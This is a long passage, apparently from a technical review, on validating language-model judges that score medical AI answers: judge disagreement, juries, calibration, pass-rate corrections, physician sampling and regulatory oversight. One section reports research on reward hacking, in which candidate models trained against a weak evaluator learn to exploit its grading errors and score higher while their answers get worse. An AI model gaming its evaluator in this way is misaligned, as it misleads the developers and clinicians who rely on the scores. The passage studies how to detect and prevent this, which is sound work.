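The intraclass correlation between the two evaluators was only 0.153. Self-preference can't explain the disagreement, since each evaluator scored the other's model above its own. The paper's figures don't support its claim that both evaluators separated the same two stronger candidates from the same two weaker ones. Claude scored Gemini only 10 points below itself, while GPT-4o ranked Gemini last.

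GPT-4o and Claude disagreed about how to score Gemini's answers mostly because Gemini mixed up the cases. Each candidate received all 40 cases in one session, and Dinc and Ardic confirmed 15 errors in which Gemini answered about the wrong patient. GPT-4o gave these answers almost no credit, while Claude gave them credit for good reasoning.

This amounts to an accidental mismatched-answer test, and Claude graded it leniently. If each error affected one answer, Gemini had 25 answers about the right patient, worth at most 25 × 12 = 300 points. Claude gave Gemini 431 points in total, so it must have given the 15 answers about the wrong patient at least 131 of a possible 180 points, or 73%.

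Dinc and Ardic left out human marking because they wanted to study disagreement, not accuracy, so for most answers nobody knows which evaluator was right. But a recommendation for another patient's arteries is no use to this one, and GPT-4o's reading is much closer to what a hospital would want. Adding a sentence to the rubric that gives zero to an answer about the wrong patient might have removed much of the difference.

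### Updates to the same evaluator

An update from the same developer can also change the scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared the scores that old and new versions of three open models gave the same machine-learning research proposals. The new version of Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, although many people expect newer judges to be harsher. The new Gemma was stricter on a small set of test proposals, but on the main set the difference could have been due to chance.

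The new version of Mistral gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were replaced by others. An average would have hidden this failure. The model still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, and it still listed defects in a way that separated sound proposals from flawed ones, so somebody who read a few explanations would have found nothing wrong. The fault depended on the task, because the same model could still tell good from bad when it reviewed computer code.

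Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls to the model before a new version takes over, with three checks in this order:

1. Are the scores still spread out, or do most of them fall on one value?
2. Has the order of the items changed by more than it does when one version marks them twice?
3. Has only the average moved?

A medical team could run these checks on answers that its physicians have already marked, which would also show whether the new version is better or worse. The team can't assume an improvement. Yang, Hou and Yang tested 18 steps from one judge to the next larger or newer one, and accuracy clearly improved in only two, both from the very small Qwen3 1.7B to the 4B model. None of the nine steps between successive MiniMax releases made a clear difference.

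### Training a model to please the evaluator

When a developer uses the evaluator's scores for reinforcement learning, the candidate can learn to exploit the evaluator's errors. The candidate writes several answers to a question, the evaluator scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In the formula for the measured score, *s* rises both when more answers are right (*a*) and when the evaluator accepts more of the wrong ones (*f*), so training rewards both.

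Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of the improvement was real. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with rubrics, once with GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator and once with the stronger gpt-oss-120b. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that Qwen had newly learned to pass and calculated what share of the points came from criteria that all three panel models rejected.

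With GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator, the undeserved share of newly earned credit rose from 39% to 65% during training. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The gap between the two evaluators had looked smaller before training, when GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of verdicts and gpt-oss-120b on 92%. An evaluator good enough to compare finished models may therefore be a poor one to train against.

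The candidate's HealthBench score followed a similar pattern. With the weak evaluator, it peaked at 0.293 after 200 training steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong evaluator, it was still rising when training ended, at 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, from medicine and science, into three groups of similar size:

- In 36%, the answer met only part of a criterion. An evaluator might pass "Tells him to call an ambulance and not to drive himself" when the reply mentions only the ambulance.
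- In 35%, the evaluator gave credit for something the answer merely implied.
- In 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point.

The three groups of errors occurred in almost the same proportions for both evaluators, although the weak one made about seven times as many of these errors. The groups are therefore a useful list of errors to plant when testing any evaluator that uses a rubric.

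A stronger evaluator can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. When a model was trained with gpt-oss-120b as the evaluator, strong judges preferred it when they marked with the rubric but preferred the original model when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a larger effect in a small model, Qwen3-4B, trained on medical rubrics. These are its scores on two sets of HealthBench criteria:

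| Criteria | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to one case | 26.6 | 32.1 |
| General, agreed by physicians | 54.1 | 26.0 |

The case-specific score, which developers usually publish, rose by more than 5 points, but the score on the general criteria, which cover things like whether an emergency referral is clear, fell by more than half. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both general criteria for the case, one of which required a referral that wasn't buried in a long text. Shortening the answers by 42% didn't restore the lost points, so length alone wasn't the cause.

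The researchers also found the incentive without any training, by editing the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed. Mentioning a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points, and deleting the most important recommendation subtracted 0.9. A paraphrase with the same meaning changed the score by about a point, so leaving out the key advice lowered the score by no more than a change of wording could. This inexpensive test can be run before training begins.

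Testing on criteria that the developer didn't train on is a sensible precaution, but it isn't enough. *Health-SCORE* (2026) takes this precaution, training with its own rubrics and testing with separate ones written by people. The case-specific criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* were also separate from the training rubrics, and the score on them still rose while the answers got worse. The test therefore has to use a different kind of criterion, or no rubric at all.

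Disagreement between evaluators can be an early sign of grading errors. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025), GPT-4o and MedGemma-4B scored the accuracy of a small model's medical answers. The correlation between their scores fell from 0.62 to 0.31 after the small model was trained with a reward model. Training had changed the answers in ways the two evaluators scored differently, but the correlation can't show which evaluator was right.

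All of these experiments used language models to measure the damage. The panel in Mahmoud and colleagues' study had been checked against human experts, with a macro-F1 of about 0.8 for each member, and physicians had written the general criteria in HealthBench. But physicians did not rate the answers as training went on, so the true size of the effect is uncertain. It could be larger than these figures suggest, because a reference model misses any errors it shares with the evaluator. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a smaller loss when the judge was related to the training evaluator.

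In the missing experiment, physicians would compare answers from several points in training without knowing which came first. The developer would stop training when the evaluator's score kept rising but the physicians' ratings didn't. Trying dozens of prompts or model versions and keeping the one that scores highest also selects for answers that exploit the evaluator's errors, so developers who do this need a less demanding version of the same check even if they never train on the evaluator's scores.

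### Errors, tests and warning signs

| Error | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards length | Pair answers with the wrong questions, and pad one of two equal answers | Long mismatched answers keep their scores, or padding wins |
| Misses harm | Plant clinical errors, and include answers that physicians failed | Spoiled and sound versions get the same score |
| Is overconfident | Offer "cannot tell", and delete a fact the verdict depends on | Few abstentions, or abstentions unrelated to errors |
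| Fails in another language or setting | Repeat the validation there with local physicians | Agreement falls further than it does among the physicians |
| Marks some candidates less accurately | Calculate agreement separately for each candidate | Agreement varies more than it does among physicians |
| Depends on order | Swap the two answers | The winner changes |
| Is unstable | Mark the same answers three times, and vary the wording or scale | Verdicts change although the answers haven't |
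| Shifts after an update or replacement | Have the old and new evaluators mark the same answers | Scores bunch on one value, or candidates change places |
| Becomes a target in training | Have physicians compare answers from several stages of training | The evaluator's score rises and the physicians' ratings don't |

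## Reducing and correcting the evaluator's errors

A team that has measured its evaluator's errors can try to prevent them, adjust the scores to account for them, or send doubtful cases to physicians. Changing the evaluator costs far less than physicians' time, so the cheaper remedies are worth trying first.

### An evaluator from another family

Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, tested a prompt that told models to list missing evidence and not to commit to a diagnosis or treatment when the evidence was insufficient. Four models each answered 300 clinical questions with and without the prompt. The main judge, GPT-5.4-nano, labeled 49.3% of answers unsafely overconfident without the prompt and 24.7% with it. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same answers, the reduction was 13.1 percentage points, compared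 with 24.7 points under GPT-5.4-nano.

Among 3,534 answers that both judges marked, GPT-5.4-nano flagged 1,147 that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet flagged only 15 that GPT-5.4-nano accepted. Two clinicians reviewed a sample of the answers that only GPT-5.4-nano had flagged, and agreed with Sonnet on all 46 that could be judged.

Sonnet was clearly the better judge of safe answers, though perhaps because it is a larger model and not because it comes from a different model family. Nobody knows whether it also catches unsafe ones. In the sample meant to test this, Sonnet marked only one answer that the clinicians considered unsafe. A second judge is therefore most useful for showing how much a result depends on the judge. Physicians still have to decide which judge is right.

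### Specific criteria and reference answers

More precise instructions can help any judge. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Zeneli and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond to people with signs of psychosis. They turned 16 published case descriptions into user messages, and four models replied to each. They then wrote seven yes-or-no criteria with advice from psychologists and psychiatrists. Two people without clinical training marked every reply on every criterion (448 combinations), then settled their disagreements together.

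Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed perfectly with this consensus on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help (a kappa of 1.00). On whether a reply embellished the user's delusion, the majority vote of three judges reached a kappa of only 0.34. Embellishment is harder to judge because a judge has to decide where sympathy ends and embellishment begins, while a referral is either in the text or not. The criterion would be easier to apply if it named a specific behaviour. For example, when one user described green shadows that wanted to kill him, Llama suggested that he create a protective barrier. The criterion "advises the user on defending himself against the imagined threat" would cover that reply and leave much less room for interpretation.

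A reference answer takes more effort to produce because physicians have to work through the case, but it can then be used to grade every AI answer to that case. In the hospital study described below, pairs of physicians wrote reference diagnoses for 300 cases, and three judges used them to grade about ten AI diagnoses per case.

### When a jury helps

A jury combines several judges' verdicts, usually by majority vote or averaging. Suppose the man with chest pain says he took sildenafil last night, and a reply tells him to use a nitroglycerin spray. Taken together, the two drugs can dangerously lower blood pressure. If one judge misses this and two catch it, the majority fails the reply, correcting the mistake. If all three judges have the same gap in their medical knowledge, they all pass the reply, and their agreement makes the wrong verdict more convincing than if it came from a single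 judge.

Now suppose each judge misses 20% of such contraindications. If their misses are independent, at least two of the three miss the same one with a probability of

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

If three judges each miss 20% of contraindications and their errors are independent, a majority vote roughly halves the error rate. If they always miss the same contraindications, the jury still misses 20% and costs three times as much as a single judge. A jury can also do worse than its best member, because two judges that miss the same contraindication will outvote a third that catches it.

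For dangerous errors, a jury of three judges could fail a reply whenever any judge objects. If each judge misses 20% of these errors and the judges err independently, the jury would miss under 1%. But if each judge also wrongly fails 5% of good replies, the jury would wrongly fail 14% of them, and errors that all three judges miss would still get through.

Real judges fall between these extremes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent votes a jury is worth:

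effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another in 1,000 non-medical examples. Their *ρ* was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 examples, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

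Combining judges from different model families helps a little. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested judges on product descriptions from online shops and found that their errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. By Kohli's formula, three judges from one family would be worth about 1.5 independent votes, and three from different families about 1.8. All 21 judges in *SynthAVE* were worth only 2.6 independent votes, but together they did better than any single judge.

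In medicine, the best single judge has often done as well as a jury of three or better:

| Task | Measure | Best single judge | Jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to people with psychosis | Kappa with human consensus | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Published hospital cases | Agreement with physicians | 87% | 83% |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | Agreement with physicians | 68% | 44% |

The psychosis result comes from Reese and colleagues, who used no judge from the same family as a model it marked. The difference between 0.75 and 0.74 is too small to matter, and the other two judges reached only 0.68 and 0.56. The other results come from Buckley and colleagues, who averaged the scores of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the landmark cases, Gemini agreed with physicians 68% of the time and the other two agreed 30% of the time or less, so averaging moved the jury's scores away from Gemini's.

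But Gemini was not the best judge on any of the other four tasks. A team without physicians' marks can't tell which judge to pick, and a jury at least protects it from relying entirely on the worst one. A jury improved agreement only slightly in the Rwandan study, reached low agreement in MedHELM, and reduced self-preference without removing it in Pombal and colleagues' tests.

### A jury on 300 hospital cases

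Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, ran a much more detailed test with records from public hospitals in South Africa. Panels of two internists or two paediatricians studied 300 cases, agreed on their own diagnoses and wrote down their reasoning. They then scored one AI diagnosis for each case, and the ward doctors' diagnosis for 30 of them, from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

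- the main diagnosis
- the differential diagnosis, which lists the possibilities at admission
- the clinical reasoning, for AI diagnoses only
- the patient's safety if doctors acted on the diagnosis.

Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 each scored 3,334 diagnoses on the same scales, using the panel's diagnosis and reasoning as the answer key. The jury's score was the average of the three. The panels had scored only about 330 of these diagnoses, so every comparison with physicians uses only those. New panels also re-scored 30 AI diagnoses with the same information the jury had.

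| Dimension | Jury's scores lower by | Re-scorers' scores lower by | Jury's rank correlation with panel | Re-scorers' rank correlation with panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main diagnosis | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Differential diagnosis | 1.27 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Clinical reasoning | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Patient safety | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

The jury was about a point stricter than the panels but ranked the diagnoses in largely the same order. It apparently matched the panels' ranking better than the human re-scorers did, although 30 diagnoses are too few to measure the re-scorers' agreement with the panels precisely. For the main diagnosis, that agreement was a correlation of 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.67.

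Rouillard and colleagues also counted severe errors, in which the panel rated a diagnosis dangerous (1 or 2 for safety) and another evaluator scored it at least 3 points higher. The jury made this error on 4.2% of the dangerous diagnoses and the re-scorers on 16.7%. These percentages are consistent with 4 errors in 95 diagnoses and 2 in 12. The researchers estimated a probability of about 96% that the jury's true error rate is lower than the re-scorers'.

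The jury's strictness probably explains some of this result. An evaluator that scores everything a point too low will rarely score a dangerous diagnosis 3 points too high. The comparison used the jury's raw scores, so anyone who later raises those scores to match the panels should count the severe errors again.

The jury's rate of severe errors was also no lower than the 3.2% of its best member, o3. In eight cases at least one judge made a severe error, and in five of those a majority did. In one case, the panel had considered a stroke patient's age, which none of the judges had been told, so adding more judges wouldn't have helped. In another, the panel mistakenly marked the diagnosis as dangerous for omitting tuberculosis, which the diagnosis included.

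The judges showed no clear preference for their own vendors' models. They scored those models' diagnoses at most 0.041 points higher on the five-point scale, and all four confidence intervals included zero. Buckley and colleagues also found no systematic self-preference in their three leading judges, but in the Stanford study by Ansari and colleagues, every judge favoured its own answers. Those judges had no answer key, whereas the hospital judges compared each diagnosis with the panel's, which leaves less room for style to affect the score. This explanation is untested, since the models and tasks also differed.

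### Calibrating scores to physicians' scores

Rouillard and colleagues corrected the jury's strictness with isotonic regression. This method replaces each score a judge gives with the average score physicians gave the answers that received it, without reversing the order of the judge's scores.

Suppose a judge gives equal numbers of answers each score from 1 to 5, and physicians' averages for the five groups are 2.1, 3.0, 2.8, 4.2 and 4.6. The third average is lower than the second, so the method merges those two groups at 2.9:

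| Judge's score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated score | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.6 |

The researchers fitted a separate curve for each judge and dimension and tested the curves on diagnoses left out of the fitting. The average difference from the panels fell to zero. The typical error (root mean squared error) fell from about 1.4 points to 1.0 for the main diagnosis, and from 1.7 to 1.3 for safety. An error of 1.3 on a scale of 1 to 5 is still large, so the calibrated scores are better suited to averages than to decisions about single patients.

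Calibration hardly changed the order of the diagnoses, because isotonic regression can create ties but can't reverse the order of two scores from the same judge. In *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026), a model called Jev gave a large group of sentences an average error probability of 0.4%, but 16.7% of them contained an error. Calibration barely changed Jev's ability to tell faulty sentences from sound ones, and it won't enable a judge to tell dangerous answers from safe ones if the judge couldn't already do so.

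Calibration can also shrink real differences between candidates. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), the companion study to the jury test, the gap between the best and worst candidates fell from 29% to 13% after calibration. The raw scores may have exaggerated the gap, but an example with pass-or-fail verdicts shows how calibration can shrink such a gap too much.

Suppose half the answers in the calibration sample are good, and the evaluator passes 90% of good answers and fails 80% of bad ones. An answer it passes then has an 82% chance of being good, and one it fails has an 11% chance. The evaluator passes 76% of the answers from a candidate that is right 80% of the time, so the calibrated score is

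0.76 × 0.82 + 0.24 × 0.11 = 0.65

A candidate that is right 80% of the time gets a calibrated score of 65%, and one that is right 20% of the time gets 35%. The true gap of 60 points shrinks to 30 because calibration treats every answer as if it came from the average candidate in the calibration sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that this kind of correction is biased whenever the calibration sample and the test contain different shares of good answers.

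Developers can also retrain the judge on physicians' scores. Buckley and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, on 2 to 46 cases per task. Its agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 percentage points, and it matched or beat the jury of three leading models on all five tasks. Putting five scored examples in the prompt instead was less reliable, and on one task it lowered agreement from 76% to 67%. The trained judge can run inside a hospital, so patients' records don't have to leave it. But the judge also learns the physicians' scoring habits, so if they grade leniently, it will too.

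### Correcting a pass rate

When the result is a pass rate, a team can correct it with the evaluator's two error rates. As before, *s* is the measured pass rate, *a* the true one, *m* the share of good answers that the evaluator rejects and *f* the share of bad answers that it accepts:

*s* = *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

Collecting the terms with *a* gives

*s* − *f* = *a*(1 − *m* − *f*)

*a* = (*s* − *f*) ÷ (1 − *m* − *f*)

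The statisticians Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests. Suppose an evaluator passes 80% of a candidate's answers, and physicians' marks show that it passes 95% of good answers and fails 70% of bad ones. Then *m* is 0.05, *f* is 0.30, and the true pass rate is

(0.80 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.05 − 0.30) = 0.769

The corrected figure of 76.9% is less certain than the raw one because the error rates are estimates. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. With 1,000 machine-marked answers, and physicians' marks on 100 good and 100 bad answers, the interval runs from about 70% to 84%.

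If physicians instead marked a random 200 of the candidate's answers and ignored the evaluator, the interval would be about 71% to 83%. So for a single candidate, the correction saves no physician time here. Lee and colleagues also found that on Chatbot Arena, a public comparison of chatbots, none of seven judges was accurate enough to improve on the same number of human marks alone. The correction could help with a more accurate judge or an easier task.

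The correction can also fail completely. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to film recommendations with only three human-marked failures, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. When an evaluator misses most failures, 1 − *m* − *f* is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies small errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that if such an evaluator reports no failures, that result puts no limit on the true failure rate.

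### Why one correction can't serve every candidate

The correction would save a lot of work if a team could measure the error rates once and use them for every candidate. But suppose the same evaluator fails only 50% of its own model's bad answers, while still passing 95% of the good ones. A measured pass rate of 80% now becomes

(0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.05 − 0.50) = 0.667

If two candidates both had a measured score of 80%, but one was unrelated to the evaluator and the other ran on the evaluator's model, their true scores would differ by 10 points. Applying the same correction to both would give each 76.9% and hide that difference.

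Correcting a judge's marks with the same error rates for every model can favour the wrong model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and its raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A shared correction put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded the true difference. Using separate error rates for each model removed most of this bias, but the resulting interval ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

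The medical data from Afrasyab show the same problem. In a sample chosen to include more unsafe answers, GPT-5.4-nano flagged all the answers that clinicians considered unsafe and 45% of those they considered safe. Applying these rates to the ordinary answers, 49.3% of which it flagged, gives a believable result:

(0.493 − 0.45) ÷ (1 − 0.45) = 0.08

For answers written with the cautious prompt, the same calculation gives −37%, which is impossible. The judge must have raised far fewer false alarms on cautious answers, so its error rate depended on how the answer was written. It probably also depended on which model wrote the answer. GPT-5.4-nano flagged more answers than Sonnet did, by 54 percentage points for answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash but by less than 5 for answers from Grok 4.3.

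A single correction can't work for all candidates when the evaluator's errors depend on which candidate wrote the answer. Physicians have to mark some answers from each candidate to find out whether they do, and those marks provide most of what the team needs to correct each candidate's scores separately.

### Using a small physician-marked sample

A method called prediction-powered inference uses those marks more efficiently. Physicians mark a small random sample of one candidate's answers, and the evaluator marks all of them. The team subtracts the physicians' pass rate on the sample from the evaluator's pass rate on the same sample, then subtracts that difference from the evaluator's overall pass rate.

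Suppose an evaluator passes 80% of 5,000 answers. Physicians mark 200 of these and pass 150 (75%), while the evaluator passes 158 of the same 200 (79%). The evaluator is 4 points too lenient on the sample, so the corrected pass rate is 80% − 4% = 76%. Another way to write this is

estimate = *P* + *λ*(*E*(all) − *E*(sample))

where *P* is the physicians' pass rate on the sample, *E* is the evaluator's pass rate, and *λ* is 1. A refined version, PPI++, chooses *λ* to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the evaluator is nearly useless, *λ* falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the physicians alone. This is a major advantage over dividing by 1 − *m* − *f*, which becomes unstable in the same situation.

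With the error rates from the earlier example, the physicians' 200 marks alone would give a margin of error of about 5.8 points, and PPI++ reduces it to about 4.3. Without the evaluator, physicians would have to mark roughly 360 answers to get the same precision. The gain can be smaller. On one set of tasks in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024), earlier versions of the method narrowed the confidence interval to 93% of its usual width, and the paper's version narrowed it to 85%. Kohli cites a proof that no such method can reduce the number of human marks needed by more than half when the evaluator is no more capable than the model it grades.

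In Fiedler's biology test, the judge was so poor that no correction was fully reliable. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, when the true lead was 4.8, just outside the estimate's interval (5.9 to 23.7).

The sample has to resemble the answers the team wants to score. Including extra dangerous answers, as recommended for measuring missed harm, would bias the simple version. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) divides the answers into groups and corrects each one separately. A medical team could treat emergencies as one group, have physicians mark more of them, and then combine the groups' results, weighting each by its share of the full test.

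### Choosing which cases physicians see

A random sample is best for estimating a pass rate, but finding and fixing individual errors calls for more selective review. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) compared three ways of choosing cases for clinicians. A language model had worked out the sequence of treatments that each of 136 patients had received, and clinicians reviewed cases until errors remained in only 5%. In repeated tests on parts of this group, they had to review:

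| How the researchers chose cases | Share reviewed |
|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% |
| By the model's own confidence | 62.2% |
| By evidence-calibrated selection | 44.6% |

The evidence-based score was low for patients with rare or contested treatment changes, which are the cases a clinician would want to check. The model's own confidence also helped, but much less. Even the best method sent nearly half the cases to clinicians, so selective review reduces their work but still leaves them a lot to do.

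Rouillard and colleagues used their jury to look for mistakes in the hospital's own diagnoses. If several models all disagree with a diagnosis, it may be wrong, so they chose 54% of the panels' cases from those where the jury had scored every AI model badly against the ward's diagnosis. The panels rejected the ward's diagnosis in 137 of the 300 cases, and did so more often where the jury's safety scores were lower.

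Physicians need to review some of the answers that all the judges passed. If they review only the cases on which judges disagree, they will miss the errors the judges share. The three judges that overlooked the sildenafil agreed with one another, so no physician would review their verdict under that rule.

A team that sends physicians only the answers an evaluator flagged can't measure how much harm the evaluator misses. Afrasyab therefore chose 72 answers without looking at any judge's verdict, favouring questions with information removed and prompts that forced the model to commit to an answer, because unsafe answers were more likely there. Of the 66 that physicians could judge, a majority of physicians considered six unsafe, and GPT-5.4-nano had flagged all six. With only six unsafe answers, the true detection rate could be as low as 61%.

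The physicians' marks also need checking. In another part of the study, one reviewer marked 5.8% of answers unsafe in one set and 87.8% in a later set, and gave almost identical reasons for 79 of the 90 items in the later set. Afrasyab excluded the later set of marks. Including some answers with an obvious verdict, or repeating a few items, would help catch such problems early.

When physicians see a selected sample, the error rate has to account for the selection. Suppose two judges disagree on 100 of 1,000 answers. Physicians review all 100, along with a random 100 of the other 900, and find that the main evaluator was wrong on 30 of the disputed answers and 2 of the undisputed ones. That is 32 errors in 200 answers, or 16%, but each undisputed answer in the sample stands for nine:

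(30 + 2 × 9) ÷ 1,000 = 4.8%

More than a third of the estimated errors are among the answers that nobody disputed, and that part of the estimate rests on just two observed mistakes. If the team cares most about errors that every judge misses, it should have physicians review more of the undisputed answers. Most versions of prediction-powered inference assume a sampling plan fixed in advance, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), so choosing the next cases based on earlier results requires more advanced methods.

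## Who carries out the audit and what it must report

Whoever checks an evaluator decides which answers physicians mark, which agreement figure to publish and how large a shortfall to accept. Each decision can make the same evaluator look better or worse, so readers need to know who made it and what they had to gain.

### Who checks evaluators now

Benchmark authors usually carry out the first check. They have each physician's votes, the drafts of the rubric and the prompts they rejected. But they want other people to use the benchmark, and a poor result for its evaluator would discourage that. Zhao and colleagues, for example, wrote the acceptance rule for Med Evidence Bench and then applied it to their own evaluator.

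Developers who rank their own models have a more direct conflict of interest. OpenAI built HealthBench, supplied its grader and tests its own models on the benchmark, and Google had AMIE rate AMIE's own consultations. A developer can run checks that nobody else can, such as comparing unreleased versions of a model. But it also decides which results to publish, and outsiders can't tell how many studies it left unpublished. OpenAI did release physicians' judgements along with HealthBench, which is why so much of the independent evidence about graders comes from that benchmark.

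Academics have used those judgements to repeat OpenAI's check and to study why physicians disagree. Most gain nothing from how a particular candidate ranks, although a surprising fault is easier to publish than a confirmation. Some have their own models to rank, as the *MeditronFO* team did when it compared graders. Academics have only what the developer released, so they must pay for physicians' marks on any new kind of answer.

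An outside auditor would have access to unpublished material and no stake in the ranking. For medical evaluators, this role is still mostly a proposal. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is considering whether independent third parties could run benchmarks, look after test data and provide expert adjudicators, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The law firm WSGR notes that the FDA cites two of its existing programmes as possible templates, but doesn't suggest that either covers this work now.

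Outside auditors can have conflicts of interest too. If the developer pays for the audit, the auditor has a reason to please the developer. A contract that lets the auditor publish whatever it finds would help, and so would having hospitals pay for the audit together.

### What released data makes possible

Anyone with the physicians' individual verdicts and the grader's prompt can run checks that a published average doesn't allow. They can test a different grader on the same answers without hiring a physician, calculate agreement for each criterion, count the harmful answers that the grader passed, and see where the physicians disagreed with each other.

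Reporting the prompt is as important as reporting the verdicts, because a small change in wording can change many marks. Li, Akhtar and colleagues found that 40% of the studies they reviewed didn't report their prompt templates. They recommend recording the exact model version, the dates of access, the temperature (which controls how random the output is) and the random seeds.

A hospital can't rerun a closed evaluator once the company withdraws that version, even if the hospital's records are complete. It can store an open-weight evaluator such as gpt-oss-120b and run it again years later.

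Outsiders also can't inspect a closed model's training data, so they can't tell whether a new evaluator trained on physicians' verdicts published with an older benchmark. If it did, its agreement with those verdicts partly measures memorisation. Publishing the verdicts helps auditors now but makes the data less useful for testing later models. A reasonable compromise is to publish most of the verdicts and leave the rest with an organisation that doesn't develop models. The FDA is asking about a similar arrangement, in which third parties would keep test datasets sealed.

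### What regulators and standards bodies have published

The FDA addressed evaluators most directly in its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper outlines a way to test medical AI much as doctors are tested, first on benchmarks and then under clinical conditions. Under this approach, adjudicators should be independent of both the company that sells the device and the developer of the underlying model. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes the FDA as writing that the expectations "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM".

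Taken literally, this means an OpenAI model couldn't adjudicate a device built on another OpenAI model. Innolitics adds that the evaluator must be validated against a sample marked by people. This requirement is sensible, but it is Innolitics's own interpretation, and the company builds such evaluators for clients.

The discussion paper isn't guidance, and the FDA says it doesn't set out what evidence the agency expects, so it gives developers no minimum level of agreement with physicians to meet. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper also leaves open how much scrutiny each level of risk requires, and that formal policy could be months or years away. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026.

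Three FDA scientists took a clearer position a year earlier. In *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare*, Garcia, Sidulova and Badano (2025) write that an evaluator must be shown to reproduce human assessment adequately before it is used to monitor a device on the market. It then needs periodic rechecking, because its errors carry over into the assessment of the device. They don't define "adequately", and their paper is research, not a binding requirement.

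The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and the regulator test new devices together. In the pilot, Philips used a language model to write artificial radiology reports and tried using AI to judge their quality. MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) calls the results promising but reports that the AI judge had some limitations.

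A second phase of the programme ended in May 2026. MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) lists four key recommendations, which cover planned changes to devices, the intended purpose of software, AI in laboratory tests, and governance. None mentions language-model evaluators. The full account, MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report*, isn't formal guidance either.

Li, Akhtar and colleagues summarise the EU's AI Act as classifying medical AI as high-risk and requiring transparency and human oversight. EU device law also requires independent organisations, called notified bodies, to assess higher-risk medical software before it goes on sale. A developer might include an evaluator's scores in its evidence, but the high-risk classification doesn't specify how accurate the evaluator must be. A notified body would be well placed to ask the developer about the evaluator's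 accuracy.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group of health systems, companies and other organisations, recommends using language models as evaluators for some tasks. For AI-written clinical summaries, CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* suggests that a language model break a reference summary into separate claims and compare them with the AI's summary. Evaluators tend to do well on narrow tasks like this. For health-advice chatbots, CHAI recommends measures such as how closely replies match reference answers.

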